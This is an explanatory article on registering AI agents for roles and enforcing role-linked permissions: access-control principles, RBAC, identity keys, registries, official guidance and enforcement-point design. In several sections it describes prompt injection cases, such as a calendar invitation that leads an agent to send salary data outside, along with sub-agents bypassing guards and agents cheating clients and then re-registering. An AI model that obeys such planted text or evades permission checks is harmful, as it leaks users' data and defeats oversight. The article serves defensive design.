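# Role registration and role-linked permissions for autonomous AI agents

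## What does it mean to register an AI agent for a role?

Role registration limits what an AI agent can do inside a shared computer system. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as searching a database, running code, sending email or placing an order, with limited human supervision. The agent enters the system through a registration that records one or more functions it will perform, such as "data analyst" or "code executor". The system attaches a fixed set of permissions to each function and allows only the requests that those permissions cover. An agent registered as a data analyst could then read the sales tables but could not run code, even if it tried to.

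The idea of registering AI agents for roles comes from a single paragraph in *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025). The underlying method dates from the 1970s, when operators of multi-user computers began attaching permissions to job functions, and security engineers have standard terms for its parts.

### The vocabulary of access control

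Access control governs who may do what to which resource. Many of its terms go back to the glossary in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which is still useful. It defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and which people can therefore hold to account. A person, a service or an AI agent can be a principal. Authenticating a principal means verifying its identity, and authorising it means granting it access to something. A permission is a particular form of access, such as reading a file as opposed to writing to it.

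*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates authentication from authorisation. Authentication establishes which agent sent a request, while authorisation determines whether that agent may perform this action, for this user, as part of this task. An authenticated agent's request may still have to be refused. The paper adds that a model's decision to call a tool is never itself an authorisation. The model only proposes the call, and a component outside the model, the enforcement point, must allow or block it. Role registration depends entirely on the enforcement point, because a restriction written only in the agent's instructions has no effect if the model disregards it.

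Saltzer and Schroeder also listed eight design principles, and role registration uses several of them. Least privilege means that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. This mainly limits the damage that an accident or error can do. It also leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. In their airline example of divided authority, a reservation clerk can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the clerk can supply, while a boarding clerk can also print the full passenger list. The airline might keep the list from the reservation clerk so that, if the police ask for it, someone at the right level reviews the request.

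Under complete mediation, "every access to every object must be checked for authority." The rule applies during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation. It also calls for designers to be wary of any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check, since the principal's authority may have changed in between. Under a related principle, fail-safe defaults, the system refuses any request that no rule permits. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because a legitimate user soon complains about a missing permission, while a missing prohibition may go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

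### Role-based access control

An administrator could satisfy all of these principles by writing a separate list of permissions for each principal, but in a large organisation the lists soon become unmanageable. Under role-based access control (RBAC), the administrator instead grants permissions to roles and assigns principals to those roles. Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996) gave the scheme its standard formal statement in *Role-Based Access Control Models*. They argued that people join, leave and change jobs constantly while an organisation's functions change slowly, so the administrator can set a role's permissions once and afterwards manage only its membership.

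They took a "user" to be a human being, for simplicity, but remarked that the concept could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents". With agents in place of users, the base model has a set *A* of agents, a set *R* of roles, a set *P* of permissions and a set *S* of sessions, joined by two relations:

- *AA* ⊆ *A* × *R*, the agent assignments. If (*a*, *r*) is in *AA*, agent *a* may take on role *r*.
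- *PA* ⊆ *P* × *R*, the permission assignments. If (*p*, *r*) is in *PA*, role *r* carries permission *p*.

An agent can have many roles and a role many agents; the same goes for roles and permissions. A session is a stretch of activity that belongs to one agent, during which some of that agent's roles are active. Writing agent(*s*) for the agent that owns session *s*, and roles(*s*) for its active roles, the model requires

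roles(*s*) ⊆ { *r* : (agent(*s*), *r*) ∈ *AA* }.

The enforcement point then allows a request for permission *p* in session *s* if and only if (*p*, *r*) is in *PA* for some active role *r* in roles(*s*).

For example, a system might have two agents, *a*₁ and *a*₂, and two roles, data analyst and code executor. The data analyst role lets an agent read the sales table and write to a report folder. The code executor role lets an agent run code and write to the same folder. Agent *a*₁ holds only the analyst role, while *a*₂ holds both.

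| Agent | Active roles | Request | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*₁ | analyst | read sales table | allow |
| *a*₁ | analyst | run code | refuse: *a*₁ has no role that carries this permission |
| *a*₂ | executor | run code | allow |
| *a*₂ | executor | read sales table | refuse: *a*₂ holds the analyst role but it is not active |
| *a*₂ | analyst and executor | read sales table, then run code | allow both |

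The refusal of *a*₂'s request to read the sales table illustrates the purpose of sessions, which let a principal leave a powerful role switched off until a task needs it. Sandhu and colleagues count this as support for least privilege. In their base model, though, the user alone chooses which roles to activate. If a designer applies that rule unchanged to AI agents, the agent chooses which of its own roles are active, even though the scheme is supposed to contain the agent's mistakes. It seems safer to leave activation to the person who set the task, or to a component outside the agent.

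When both roles are active, *a*₂ has the permissions of both, so it can read the sales data and feed it to code, which neither role permits alone. An administrator can add a constraint to prevent this combination. The best-known constraint makes two roles mutually exclusive, so that no single principal can hold both. Companies use it to keep one person from being both purchasing manager and accounts payable manager, because holding both roles would make fraud easier.

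RBAC does not guarantee least privilege. Sandhu and colleagues describe it as neutral about policy and warn that a security officer can configure it in ways that violate the principle. For example, an administrator could attach every permission in *P* to the role "data analyst", and the formulas would still hold.

Attribute-based access control, as Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) defined it for US federal agencies, checks attributes of the requester, the resource, the operation and sometimes the surrounding conditions against a policy. It doesn't need a fixed link between role and permission, but a role can be one of the attributes, so designers can combine it with role-based access control.

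### The proposal in *Distributional AGI Safety*

Tomašev and colleagues hypothesize that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can perform any task humans routinely perform, may first appear as a "patchwork" of less capable agents that pass work to one another. In their example of a financial analysis, one agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to look for trends, and an orchestrating agent assigns the work and writes the summary. None of them could have produced the report alone. Making each agent safe individually would not determine how the group behaves, so Tomašev and colleagues propose governing the interactions as well. The agents would work inside an agent market, where agents with different owners request and supply services under common rules, with controlled connections to the outside world.

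The safeguards come in four layers. Market design sets the rules and incentives of the shared system. Baseline agent safety sets the requirements each agent must meet before entry and throughout its participation. Monitoring and oversight looks for failures as they happen, and regulatory mechanisms supply liability, standards and insurance from outside. Role registration is one of ten components in the market-design layer, along with persistent identities, reputation systems and circuit breakers that halt runaway activity. Tomašev and colleagues expect no single measure to suffice, so they rely on the layers being robust together, provided that the components' failures are largely uncorrelated. Identity and role failures are correlated, however, because a role check has to know which agent is asking. An attacker who forges an identity therefore defeats both components.

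Tomašev and colleagues would require each agent to register a set of roles, and they write that the registration "can function as a binding attestation of the agent's intended function". This goes further than the 1996 RBAC models, in which a role gives its holder permissions but doesn't commit the holder to anything. Sandhu and colleagues considered adding duties to those models but left them for further research. Tomašev and colleagues put "Obligations" in the heading of their paragraph on roles but list none, and they don't say what should happen to an agent that stays within its permissions while doing something other than what it declared. The owner is most plausibly the party bound by the registration, since another part of the framework ties every agent to a verified legal person or company.

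The market's infrastructure would programmatically link each registered role to the actions the agent can take and the information it can access. The role would determine which APIs (application programming interfaces, through which one program requests operations from another) the agent can invoke, and which database tables or search indices it can query. This link is *PA* in the notation above. The registered role would complement any access controls that organisations and individual contracts impose, and an agent's roles, and hence its permissions, would vary with the context.

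The remaining two claims fall outside RBAC. Tomašev and colleagues want to withhold information about the market's internal architecture, monitoring and oversight from every participating agent, so that none can game them. In effect, no participant's role may ever include permission to see this information. They also want actions in high-stakes domains to be taken only at the request of certified agents with sufficient security compliance. The system would check the requester's certificate in addition to its role, which is closer to attribute-based access control.

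In the 1996 model, a security officer decides both who holds a role and what the role permits. In the proposal, the agent registers its own roles, and the paragraph names nobody who could reject a registration. This is an important gap, because an owner who wanted the greatest latitude would have the agent register for every role. For the scheme to restrict anyone, some authority has to check role assignments (*AA*) as strictly as the infrastructure fixes role permissions (*PA*).

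Tomašev and colleagues neither implement nor test role registration. They describe their framework as meant for a future large-scale network of agents, not today's. On the related question of how open a market should be to the outside world, they write that researchers would have to prototype and evaluate several designs, starting with narrow, controllable uses.

### Why agents strain a scheme made for employees and fixed software

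Zhou and Zhang (2026), who survey more than thirty research systems in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, note that the industry's emerging protocols already standardise authentication and coarse categories of access. *AC4A* (2026), which presents an access-control framework for agents, therefore slightly overstates the gap when it claims that today's agents call APIs and browse the web with nothing comparable to an ordinary operating system's file permissions. The harder problem is that role-based access control (RBAC) was developed for employees and fixed programs, and agents differ from both.

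A service account, the identity companies have long given to automated programs, runs a stable program against known resources. The code fixes in advance which component calls which, so an administrator can work out what permissions the account needs before the program starts. An AI agent receives a goal, such as "triage these tickets", and works out the operations as it goes. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that must prepare a report from approved records, either by processing them locally or by sending them to a hosted analysis service. Both methods may work equally well, but the second discloses the records to another party. The smallest set of privileges the job needs therefore depends on a plan that does not yet exist when the administrator defines the role.

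In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards body NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has since released a summary of the comments, and it was still collecting feedback through its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

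The tools available to agents also change. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public repositories for one popular protocol, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. After an administrator approves an agent to read a calendar, the agent may gain access to email or payments without anyone changing its code.

Agents also act on text that strangers wrote, which makes them vulnerable to prompt injection. In the usual sequence, as Tomašev and colleagues describe it, an attacker plants text in a web page or a shared database entry, and the agent retrieves it while working and follows it as if it were an instruction. The agent may then leak private data or authorise a fraudulent payment. An employee can usually tell a letter demanding a bank transfer from an order by the boss, but a language model receives its instructions and the letter as one stream of text.

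The role check does not catch prompt injection. The request comes from the right agent, the role is active and (*p*, *r*) is in *PA*, so the enforcement point allows it. Security engineers call the agent in this case a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program led to use its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as a way around authorisation as well as a weakness of models. They also point out that the same resource can both require permission and carry the attack. For example, an agent needs permission to read an inbox, which is also where the attacker's message arrives. A role can still limit the damage, since a hijacked agent in a data analyst role can misuse the sales table but cannot run code.

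Finally, agents are easy to copy and can create further agents in the middle of a task. This can undermine separation of duties, which Sandhu and colleagues warned works only if each human being has exactly one identifier. An employer can enforce that for staff, but an agent's owner could register one copy as purchaser and a second as approver without breaking a rule that no agent may hold both roles. Numerical limits fail in the same way. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with authority to buy one item that delegates the job to two purchasing agents, each of which may buy one, so together they can buy two without either exceeding its limit. Tomašev and colleagues ask that the link from agent to legal owner extend to agents that other agents helped to create, which would require a dependable registry.

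## How can a registered role be tied to a particular agent?

A role restricts an agent only if the system can recognise that agent whenever it sends a request. Software is hard to recognise because anyone who has the files can run a second copy. Engineers usually solve this with a pair of cryptographic keys. The agent's runtime, the program that runs the model and carries out its tool calls, signs requests with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The registry links that public key to an owner, a software version and a role. Any of these links can be wrong or go out of date while the signatures remain valid.

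### Registration step by step

Several published designs cover parts of the process, and together they give a full procedure, which starts with creating a key. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a design for hardware-protected agent credentials, the agent's runtime asks a service to register it, and the service replies with a single-use random number. Secure hardware on the agent's side then creates a key pair for that service alone, along with a statement of the key's origin. The statement incorporates the random number, so an attacker cannot reuse an old statement. A private key in secure hardware is also much harder to steal than a password in a configuration file.

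The next step is to link the key to an owner. In *MAGIQ* (2026), a governance system for networks of agents, the user names the agent, signs its public key and submits both to a provider. The provider checks that the agent's identifier and network address are unique, verifies the signatures and stores the entry. This links the agent to a user account, but the account may not reveal who the user is. Tomašev and colleagues require a verified legal identity before entry, so a registrar would also have to check a passport or a company register. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a national registry of legal entities through which agents would do business. The registry would list the entities' owners and public keys, and a trading partner could check an agent's signature against it in milliseconds.

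The registry also has to record which software uses the key. Surapani and colleagues would have it list the model and runtime, the authority over the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives), the agent's memory and retrieval sources, its right to create sub-agents, and the thresholds for human approval. Some of these details can be checked automatically. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards for agents, describes how SPIRE, a system that issues credentials to running programs, checks a program before issuing it a credential. SPIRE compares properties such as the program's service account and the hash of its software image (a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes) with values registered in advance. A rogue program on the same machine therefore cannot get another program's credential just by asking for it.

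The owner then requests roles for the agent, and a reviewer compares the request with the agent's stated purpose and tools. The reviewer may approve only some of the roles, and the registry adds only the approved ones to the agent's assignments.

After approval, the agent proves that it holds the private key and receives an access token to present with its requests. In *Agent Authenticator*, the token is short-lived and works only with the agent's key, so a stolen token is useless on its own. Surapani and colleagues likewise favour a stable identity record with short-lived, narrow authority. Each renewal is a chance to check that the owner, software and role still match the registration.

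Revocation ends an agent's authority early. Surapani and colleagues list a leaked credential, abnormal calls, a detected prompt injection, a removed tool and a change of model or prompt among the triggers. Their registry marks agents as registered, active, suspended or retired, so that retiring an agent does not delete the evidence of what it did. Revocation is easiest with a central authority. In *Agent Authenticator*, when a company's identity provider revokes an agent, a signal triggers the destruction of the agent's keys. Without a central provider, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might check a credential that it is no longer valid. Current decentralised systems instead use credentials that expire quickly, which works poorly for long-running agents.

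The record below is an invented example for agent *a*₁, the data analyst, using mainly the fields that Surapani and colleagues recommend.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent identifier | example-foods:analyst-01 |
| Public key | fingerprint 7c1e…a94b; private key in secure hardware |
| Legal owner | Example Foods Ltd; registrar checked the company register on 2 November 2026 |
| Operator | sales analytics team, with a named contact |
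| Purpose | weekly sales reports |
| Model and runtime | exact model version; runtime 3.2; software hash e58d…01c7 |
| System prompt | hash 42fa…9d30; only the operator may change it |
| Memory and retrieval sources | archive of past reports; no web access |
| Roles requested | data analyst, code executor |
| Roles approved | data analyst |
| Reviewer's reason | the reports do not require new code |
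| Human approval | before any report leaves the company |
| Parent agent; sub-agents | none; may not create any |
| Issuer and dates | market registrar; 3 November 2026 to 3 May 2027 |
| Access tokens | valid for 10 minutes |
| Status | active |
| Grounds for revocation | change of model, prompt, tools or owner; leaked key; detected injection |

*Neuro-Symbolic Participation Governance for Verifiable AI Agents in Open Digital Twin Ecosystems* (2026) includes code for a much shorter record, with hashes of the agent's capabilities and policy, an issuer, an expiry time and a status. Its verification function accepts an agent if the status is active, the expiry time has not passed and the issuer is still authorised. Removing an issuer from the authorised list therefore disables every agent that issuer registered. The function does not compare the stored hashes with the running agent, so another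 component has to.

### What the attestation can establish

Tomašev and colleagues' "binding attestation" could mean proof of who registered the agent, a commitment by the owner, evidence that the agent suits the role, or technical limits that keep the agent within the role. These are easy to confuse, and cryptography does not provide all of them.

Cryptography is most useful for proving who registered. A valid signature shows that the request came from someone with the private key, but showing that this person acts for Example Foods takes an identity check. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, illustrates the difference. It has separate registries for identities, client feedback, and validators' proofs or attestations. The identity registry records the blockchain address that controls each agent. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026)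 points out that this gives the agent a persistent identity within the protocol without identifying a person or company that anyone could hold to account.

An owner can also sign a promise, for instance that the agent will only analyse sales data. The signature makes it hard for the owner to deny the promise later. Any consequence for breaking it depends on a contract or a law, and the registration would need to state the duty precisely enough for a court or arbitrator to apply.

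Evidence of suitability has to come from testing. In *AgentDID* (2026), an identity scheme for agents, issuers check which language model the agent runs and whether it can reach the tools it declares. They then record its score on a named benchmark, the benchmark's version and a reference to the full evaluation. Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026), in *TessIndex*, also want to replace self-declared abilities with verified ones. Their system puts hashes and ownership records on a blockchain and keeps detailed, changeable information on central servers. They consider ERC-8004 too lightweight to support commerce and trust alone. A hash on a blockchain can show whether anyone has altered a test result, but not whether the test was well chosen. A good benchmark score in data analysis, for example, is weak evidence that an agent will handle a company's customer records properly.

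A role restricts an agent only if the services the agent uses check that role. If a signed token lists the agent's roles, the agent can't add "code executor" to the list undetected. But if the service that runs code never checks the list, the agent can run code anyway.

### Official guidance

In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) gave joint advice in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They tell developers to build each agent as "a distinct principal" with its own keys or certificates. An organisation should keep a trusted registry, bind the identities in it to authorised roles, and periodically compare it with the agents actually running. Its systems should refuse any agent or key missing from the registry. The agencies would also prohibit agents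 from modifying their own privileges, which would prevent an agent from registering itself in any role it chooses.

The periodic comparison addresses the common problem of unknown agents. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey reported by TechInformed, 82% of enterprises had AI agents in their systems that they did not know about. Token Security commissioned the survey, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Refusing unregistered keys would stop some of these agents, but not one that logs in with an employee's password, because the system would treat it as the employee.

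In *Back to the Future*, a post of August 2026, NIST says each agent should have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it. People commonly let agents log in with the person's own credentials, and the logs then don't show which actions were the agent's and which were the person's. Long-lived API keys are also weak, because anyone who obtains the key can use it. Companies can already do much of what NIST proposes with existing standards. This is harder for consumer services, because a shop has little control over its customers' agents and may be unable to tell an agent from the customer.

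NIST began its work on the subject with the February concept paper, in which Booth and colleagues asked what metadata an agent's identity needs, whether that identity should last beyond a task, whether to tie it to particular hardware or software, and how to issue, update and revoke keys. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The NCCoE has summarised the responses, and NIST drew on them for the August post. Companies such as Okta, Cloudflare and Ericsson similarly asked for distinct agent identities in filings to a separate NIST enquiry, summarised in the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

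NIST then published ten design principles in October, in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), written with three co-authors. They treat an agent as an accountable identity, separate from the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it, as Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* explains. NIST acknowledges that today's standards do not fully meet every principle, and it plans demonstrations and a practice guide. (The "SI" in the project's current title stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.)

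NIST's concept paper leaves external agents from untrusted sources out of the project's first phase. In an agent market, almost every agent is external to almost everyone else, so the project is likely to help companies register their own agents well before it helps a market register agents belonging to strangers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* identifies a widely trusted issuer of agent credentials as the missing institution. The nearest precedent is Let's Encrypt, which issues free, automated certificates to websites, but no organisation has taken on the equivalent task for agents.

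### Roles in current products

Product documentation uses "role" in two ways. Google Cloud's *Roles and permissions* describes roles for Agent Registry that are mainly for the people who run the registry. An administrator can register and manage agents, while a viewer can only search and read the entries. These roles do not determine what a registered agent may do. Customers set that separately, through policies on which agents can communicate with which services.

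WSO2 Identity Server, by contrast, attaches roles to agents. WSO2's *Access control for agents* describes how an administrator can create an "AI Data Analysis Agent" role with access to data lakes, analytical tools and dashboards, then choose which agents hold it. This is close to what Tomašev and colleagues propose, except that the administrator assigns the role instead of the agent registering for it. WSO2 lists fine-grained, attribute-based authorisation within applications as a future improvement.

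Even a large registry can leave agents poorly separated. Dey and Viradecha (2026), in *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, audited Agentverse, an open platform whose registry held more than 36,000 agents in early 2026. The platform stored passwords and other secrets by account rather than by agent, so a compromise of one agent might expose another's secrets. Amazon made its AgentCore service generally available in October 2025, and Microsoft opened a public preview of Entra Agent ID the following month. Dey and Viradecha describe the identity systems of such large cloud providers as proprietary. It remains unresolved whether an agent from Agentverse can prove its identity and reputation on Amazon's cloud, so a role granted on one platform may not be recognized on the other.

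### Changed, copied and newly created agents

An owner may replace an agent's model while keeping the same key and registration. The reviewer approved the old model, and a registry that checks only status and expiry will not detect the change. SPIRE's check of the software image would detect it if the model is stored inside that image. Many agents instead call a model hosted by another company, which can update the model without changing the agent's software. The owner would then need a fixed model version or a promise from the host to announce changes. Otherwise, the registry would have to repeat its tests at each renewal.

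An owner with many identities can evade separation of duties and numerical limits unless these rules count all agents with the same legal owner together. The owner could still evade them by setting up several companies, so the registrar would need to know who controls each company. On a system such as ERC-8004, which lets anyone create an identity, the market cannot apply these ownership rules without adding its own identity checks.

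Reviewing each agent individually is impractical when agents create other agents. *AI Identity* notes that an agent may start and finish in less time than an ordinary login session lasts. A reviewer could instead decide in advance what kinds of sub-agent a parent may create. *Agent Authenticator* lets an agent pass on a narrower task only if its mandate allows this. The Five Eyes agencies want expiry timers and a recorded chain of grants. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says that an agent may be competent to use a permission without being competent to judge who else should have it. The right to pass on a permission should therefore be separate from the permission. Each new agent would need its own key and a record naming its parent. Its roles could be no broader than its parent's, and it would have to expire no later than its parent. Suspending the parent should normally suspend its descendants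 too, because a hijacked parent may have created them.

### Re-registering to shed a bad record

An agent that has cheated its clients can abandon its identity and register again. Gatta and colleagues model when this is profitable. In their model, clients entrust the agent with a volume of business *v* in each period, and *v* grows with the agent's reputation. An honest agent earns a fee *f* per unit of volume. A cheating agent takes a share *θ* of the current volume, pays a restart cost *κ* and begins again with a poor reputation that attracts only *v*₀. The agent values income in the next period at a fraction *β* of the same income now.

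A trusted agent has more future fees to lose by cheating, but it also has access to more money. In the limit where reputation hardly changes from one period to the next, honest work is worth *fv*/(1 − *β*), while cheating is worth *θv* − *κ* plus the discounted value of starting again at *v*₀. If *θ* exceeds *f*/(1 − *β*), a better reputation makes cheating more tempting.

Their baseline values are *θ* = 0.7, *f* = 0.06, *κ* = 0.05 and *v*₀ = 0.01, where the largest possible volume is 1. The table shows when cheating is profitable by applying the formula to these values, with no deposit at stake, and then changing the assumption about restarting.

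| *β* | Restart costs 0.05 | Restart is free | Cheater leaves for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | if *v* is above 0.446 | always | always |
| 0.95 | never | if *v* is below 0.266 | never |

At *β* = 0.90, only well-established agents cheat in the baseline. This result depends on the odd assumption that a cheater must pay 0.05 to restart, even though the new identity is worth only 0.0054 in this limit. A sensible cheater would take the money and leave, and the last column shows that cheating is then profitable at any volume. Raising the cost of registration would not deter such an agent.

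Free re-registration matters more at *β* = 0.95, where agents with little reputation can profit by repeatedly cheating and re-registering, while established agents stay honest. A restart cost of 0.0065, less than 1% of the largest possible volume, is enough to stop this cycle. These numbers are only illustrative, because an honest newcomer in this limit never builds a reputation. Gatta and colleagues also solve the full model numerically, but they do not test it on data from a real agent market.

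One proof seems to count against persistent identities. It shows that forcing a cheater to start afresh deters cheating at least as well as letting it keep its old identity with a reduced score, if the future value of reputation is the same in both cases. But it assumes that the old identity remains at least as good as a new one in both score and depth of track record. In the numerical version, one act of cheating lowers the score by only a fraction and leaves the track record in place. The proof doesn't cover a registry that permanently attaches proven fraud to the owner's record, which would leave the cheater worse off than a newcomer. The result is therefore a better reason to punish the old identity severely than to make identities disposable.

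The market can also require a deposit that the agent loses if it cheats. Deposits generally shrink the range of reputations at which cheating is profitable, but they tie up the honest agent's money. Gatta and colleagues prove that a larger deposit never increases the effort an always-honest agent puts into its work, and may reduce it. If the agent has a verified legal owner, the owner can be fined even after the agent has disappeared. At *β* = 0.90, a fine of more than a tenth of the volume entrusted to the agent would make cheating unprofitable even for an agent that never returns, if someone always detects the cheating and can collect the fine.

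## How does a role determine which APIs an agent can call and which data it can read?

The enforcement point uses an agent's registered role to allow or refuse each API call. Access to data needs further rules, because a single permitted tool, such as a database query, can return anything from a product's price to a customer's home address.

### From proposed call to log

Suppose agent *a*₁, the data analyst, needs last week's orders from the European Union. Its model generates a structured call to the tool `query_orders`, with the region, dates and requested columns as arguments. The agent's runtime sends the call and the agent's access token to the enforcement point. The enforcement point verifies the token and sends the request to a policy decision service, which determines whether *a*₁, in its active role, may make this call with these arguments. The enforcement point and the decision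 service can be one program, but keeping them separate lets many enforcement points share a policy.

If the policy allows the call, the enforcement point forwards it to the database, which applies its own permissions and returns the rows. If the policy denies the call, the database never receives it and the model gets an error message. The policy can also require a person's approval first. The enforcement point logs every decision. Surapani and colleagues would have each log entry include the arguments (with sensitive values removed), the rule that decided the case, any untrusted sources that influenced the request, and the outcome. Each entry would also contain a hash linking it to the previous one, which makes later tampering detectable.

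The agent should not hold the database password, because it could then use the password to skip the permission check. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a permission system for personal assistants that keeps the user's email and calendar credentials away from the agent and uses them only for calls the user's permissions cover.

Engineers can put the enforcement point in several places. Surapani and colleagues compare six, each with its own blind spot.

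| Place | What it can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | tool name and arguments | calls that take another path |
| In the orchestrator, which coordinates the agents | the task and the earlier steps | agents built on other frameworks |
| In a wrapper around the tool | tool name and arguments | hidden side effects of the tool |
| At a gateway in front of the tool server | the resource, the operation and the token | the user's task and what prompted the call |
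| In a sandbox or the operating system | files, processes and network connections | whether an application's action suits the task |
| In the service itself | the resource and the operation | everyone involved except the credential holder |

Surapani and colleagues describe a calendar assistant that a user has asked to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary information to an outside address, and the agent follows it. A guard in the orchestrator can refuse without recognising the text as malicious, because the user granted only calendar reading and the instruction to send mail came from an invitation. A gateway at the email service receives only a valid token and an outside recipient, so it must either block all outside mail or let this message through. But if a sub-agent contacts the email service directly, the call bypasses the orchestrator's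 guard, and only a check at the service can stop it. They therefore recommend checks at several places.

### Why the check runs outside the model, and on every request

Models are unreliable at judging their own permissions, even when nobody is attacking them. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a role system that Microsoft runs for agents managing its cloud network. It reports that agents regularly try to call tools outside their declared scope because the model hallucinates abilities it doesn't have. Zhu and colleagues asked five models to pick the narrowest permissions that would cover a given plan. The proprietary models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, found the best answer 70–83% of the time, and the open models 20–34%. Newer models would probably do better, but a model under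 an attacker's influence still can't be relied on to check for that influence.

Some developers hide forbidden tools from the model. This reduces mistakes but leaves every visible tool fully usable. Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited common agent frameworks in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* and concluded that their defaults still treat showing a tool to an agent as authorising what the agent does with it.

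A permission check at start-up also becomes outdated. The Five Eyes guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a customer-support agent that includes another company's scheduling component. The organisation grants broad access when the agent starts, and the agent keeps relying on the stored approvals. An attacker who later takes over the scheduling component can use account-management functions that should have required a new check each time. The agencies recommend that a central policy decision service verify identity and permission at every request.

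Access tokens can cause the same problem in a milder form. Ganie (2025), in *Securing AI Agents*, describes a role system for an industrial AI platform and says that role changes take effect immediately. In the paper's algorithm, however, the system copies the user's permissions into a login token and then reads them from the token. A permission that an administrator removes would therefore still work until the token expires or is cancelled. Looking up the current role at each request avoids this. In Microsoft's system, a policy change reaches the enforcement point within 30 seconds of approval.

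An agent can have more authority than it needs even when every access check is correct and up to date. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call correctly from maintaining least privilege for as long as a permission lasts. If *a*₁ finishes with the orders table on Monday but keeps access until Friday, every check during the week is correct, but an attacker who hijacks the agent on Thursday can still read the table.

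### Limits on actions

The simplest limit is a list of permitted tools, with everything else refused. This is often too coarse. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested a defence that picks the tools for each task before the agent starts and removes the others. The defence either removed a tool the task needed or left it fully available to an attacker. For instance, an assistant that may send messages only to Alice needs the messaging tool, which can also send messages to anyone else.

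Progent therefore also limits arguments. Each of its rules names a tool, states conditions on the arguments and either allows or forbids the matching calls. A call *c* passes only if

(no forbid rule matches *c*) and (at least one allow rule matches *c*).

A rule might allow `send_slack_msg` only when the recipient is `alice`. When Progent blocks a call, it normally returns a message that explains the refusal and tells the agent to continue the user's task another way.

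Since a task's needs become clear only as the agent works, Progent has a language model write the first policy from the user's request and propose changes along the way. An ordinary program then compares the old policy *P* with the proposed policy *P*′. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

Any other change needs approval. In the running example, the user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The first policy only allows the agent to search for that email. The list requires reading recent mail and posting a summary to Slack, so someone has to approve more tools. When the agent then finds the user's Slack name, the policy is narrowed to that one recipient without approval. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. If this instruction misleads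 the model that writes the policy into adding `send_email`, the change still counts as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

A registered role could be the fixed outer limit around these changing policies. Progent has "generic policies" for such lasting rules, and they take priority over the task's policy. Shi and colleagues state that combining the two never allows more than the generic policy alone, but their algorithm doesn't guarantee this, because when no generic rule matches a call, the algorithm applies the task's policy, which may allow it. An administrator who wants a firm limit therefore has to write explicit prohibitions into the generic policy.

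Rate limits restrict how often an agent can do something that is harmless once. They stop an agent stuck in a loop and slow down one that is copying a database a page at a time. Microsoft's system sets quotas for each agent and tool. When several agents share a limit, two of them can both see one purchase remaining and both buy. To prevent this, Zhou and Zhang would have the system check the remaining amount and reserve part of it in one indivisible step. A retry should carry the same identifier as the original attempt, so that the shop can recognise a duplicate. These identifiers work less well for agents than for ordinary programs, because after a timeout an agent may rewrite the order, split it or go to another shop. The system should count the first purchase as possibly made until somebody finds out whether it succeeded.

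Human approval suits actions that are costly or hard to undo. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. Surapani and colleagues argue that a prompt such as "Allow this action?" gives people too little information about the authority they are lending. They would show the operation, its arguments, the kinds of data involved and the sources that influenced the request, and let the person narrow the action as well as accept or refuse it. People who receive frequent requests learn to approve them without reading.

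### Limits on data

Data access involves several rights that are easy to grant together by accident. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), reading data, writing it and exporting it to outside systems are separate permissions. A reporting agent might be able to read data and run analyses, while an agent that moves data between systems could also write and export.

The coarsest limit on reading is by table, so the analyst may read orders but not salaries. A row limit can restrict the analyst to orders from the EU, and a column limit can leave out customers' names. It is best to enforce both in the database, which can identify the fields a query actually uses. A component that only inspects the query's text would need rules for every way of writing it, and an agent can rename a column, join two tables or sort by a hidden field. The database can also permit totals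 while withholding individual records, although a total that covers one customer reveals that customer's purchases.

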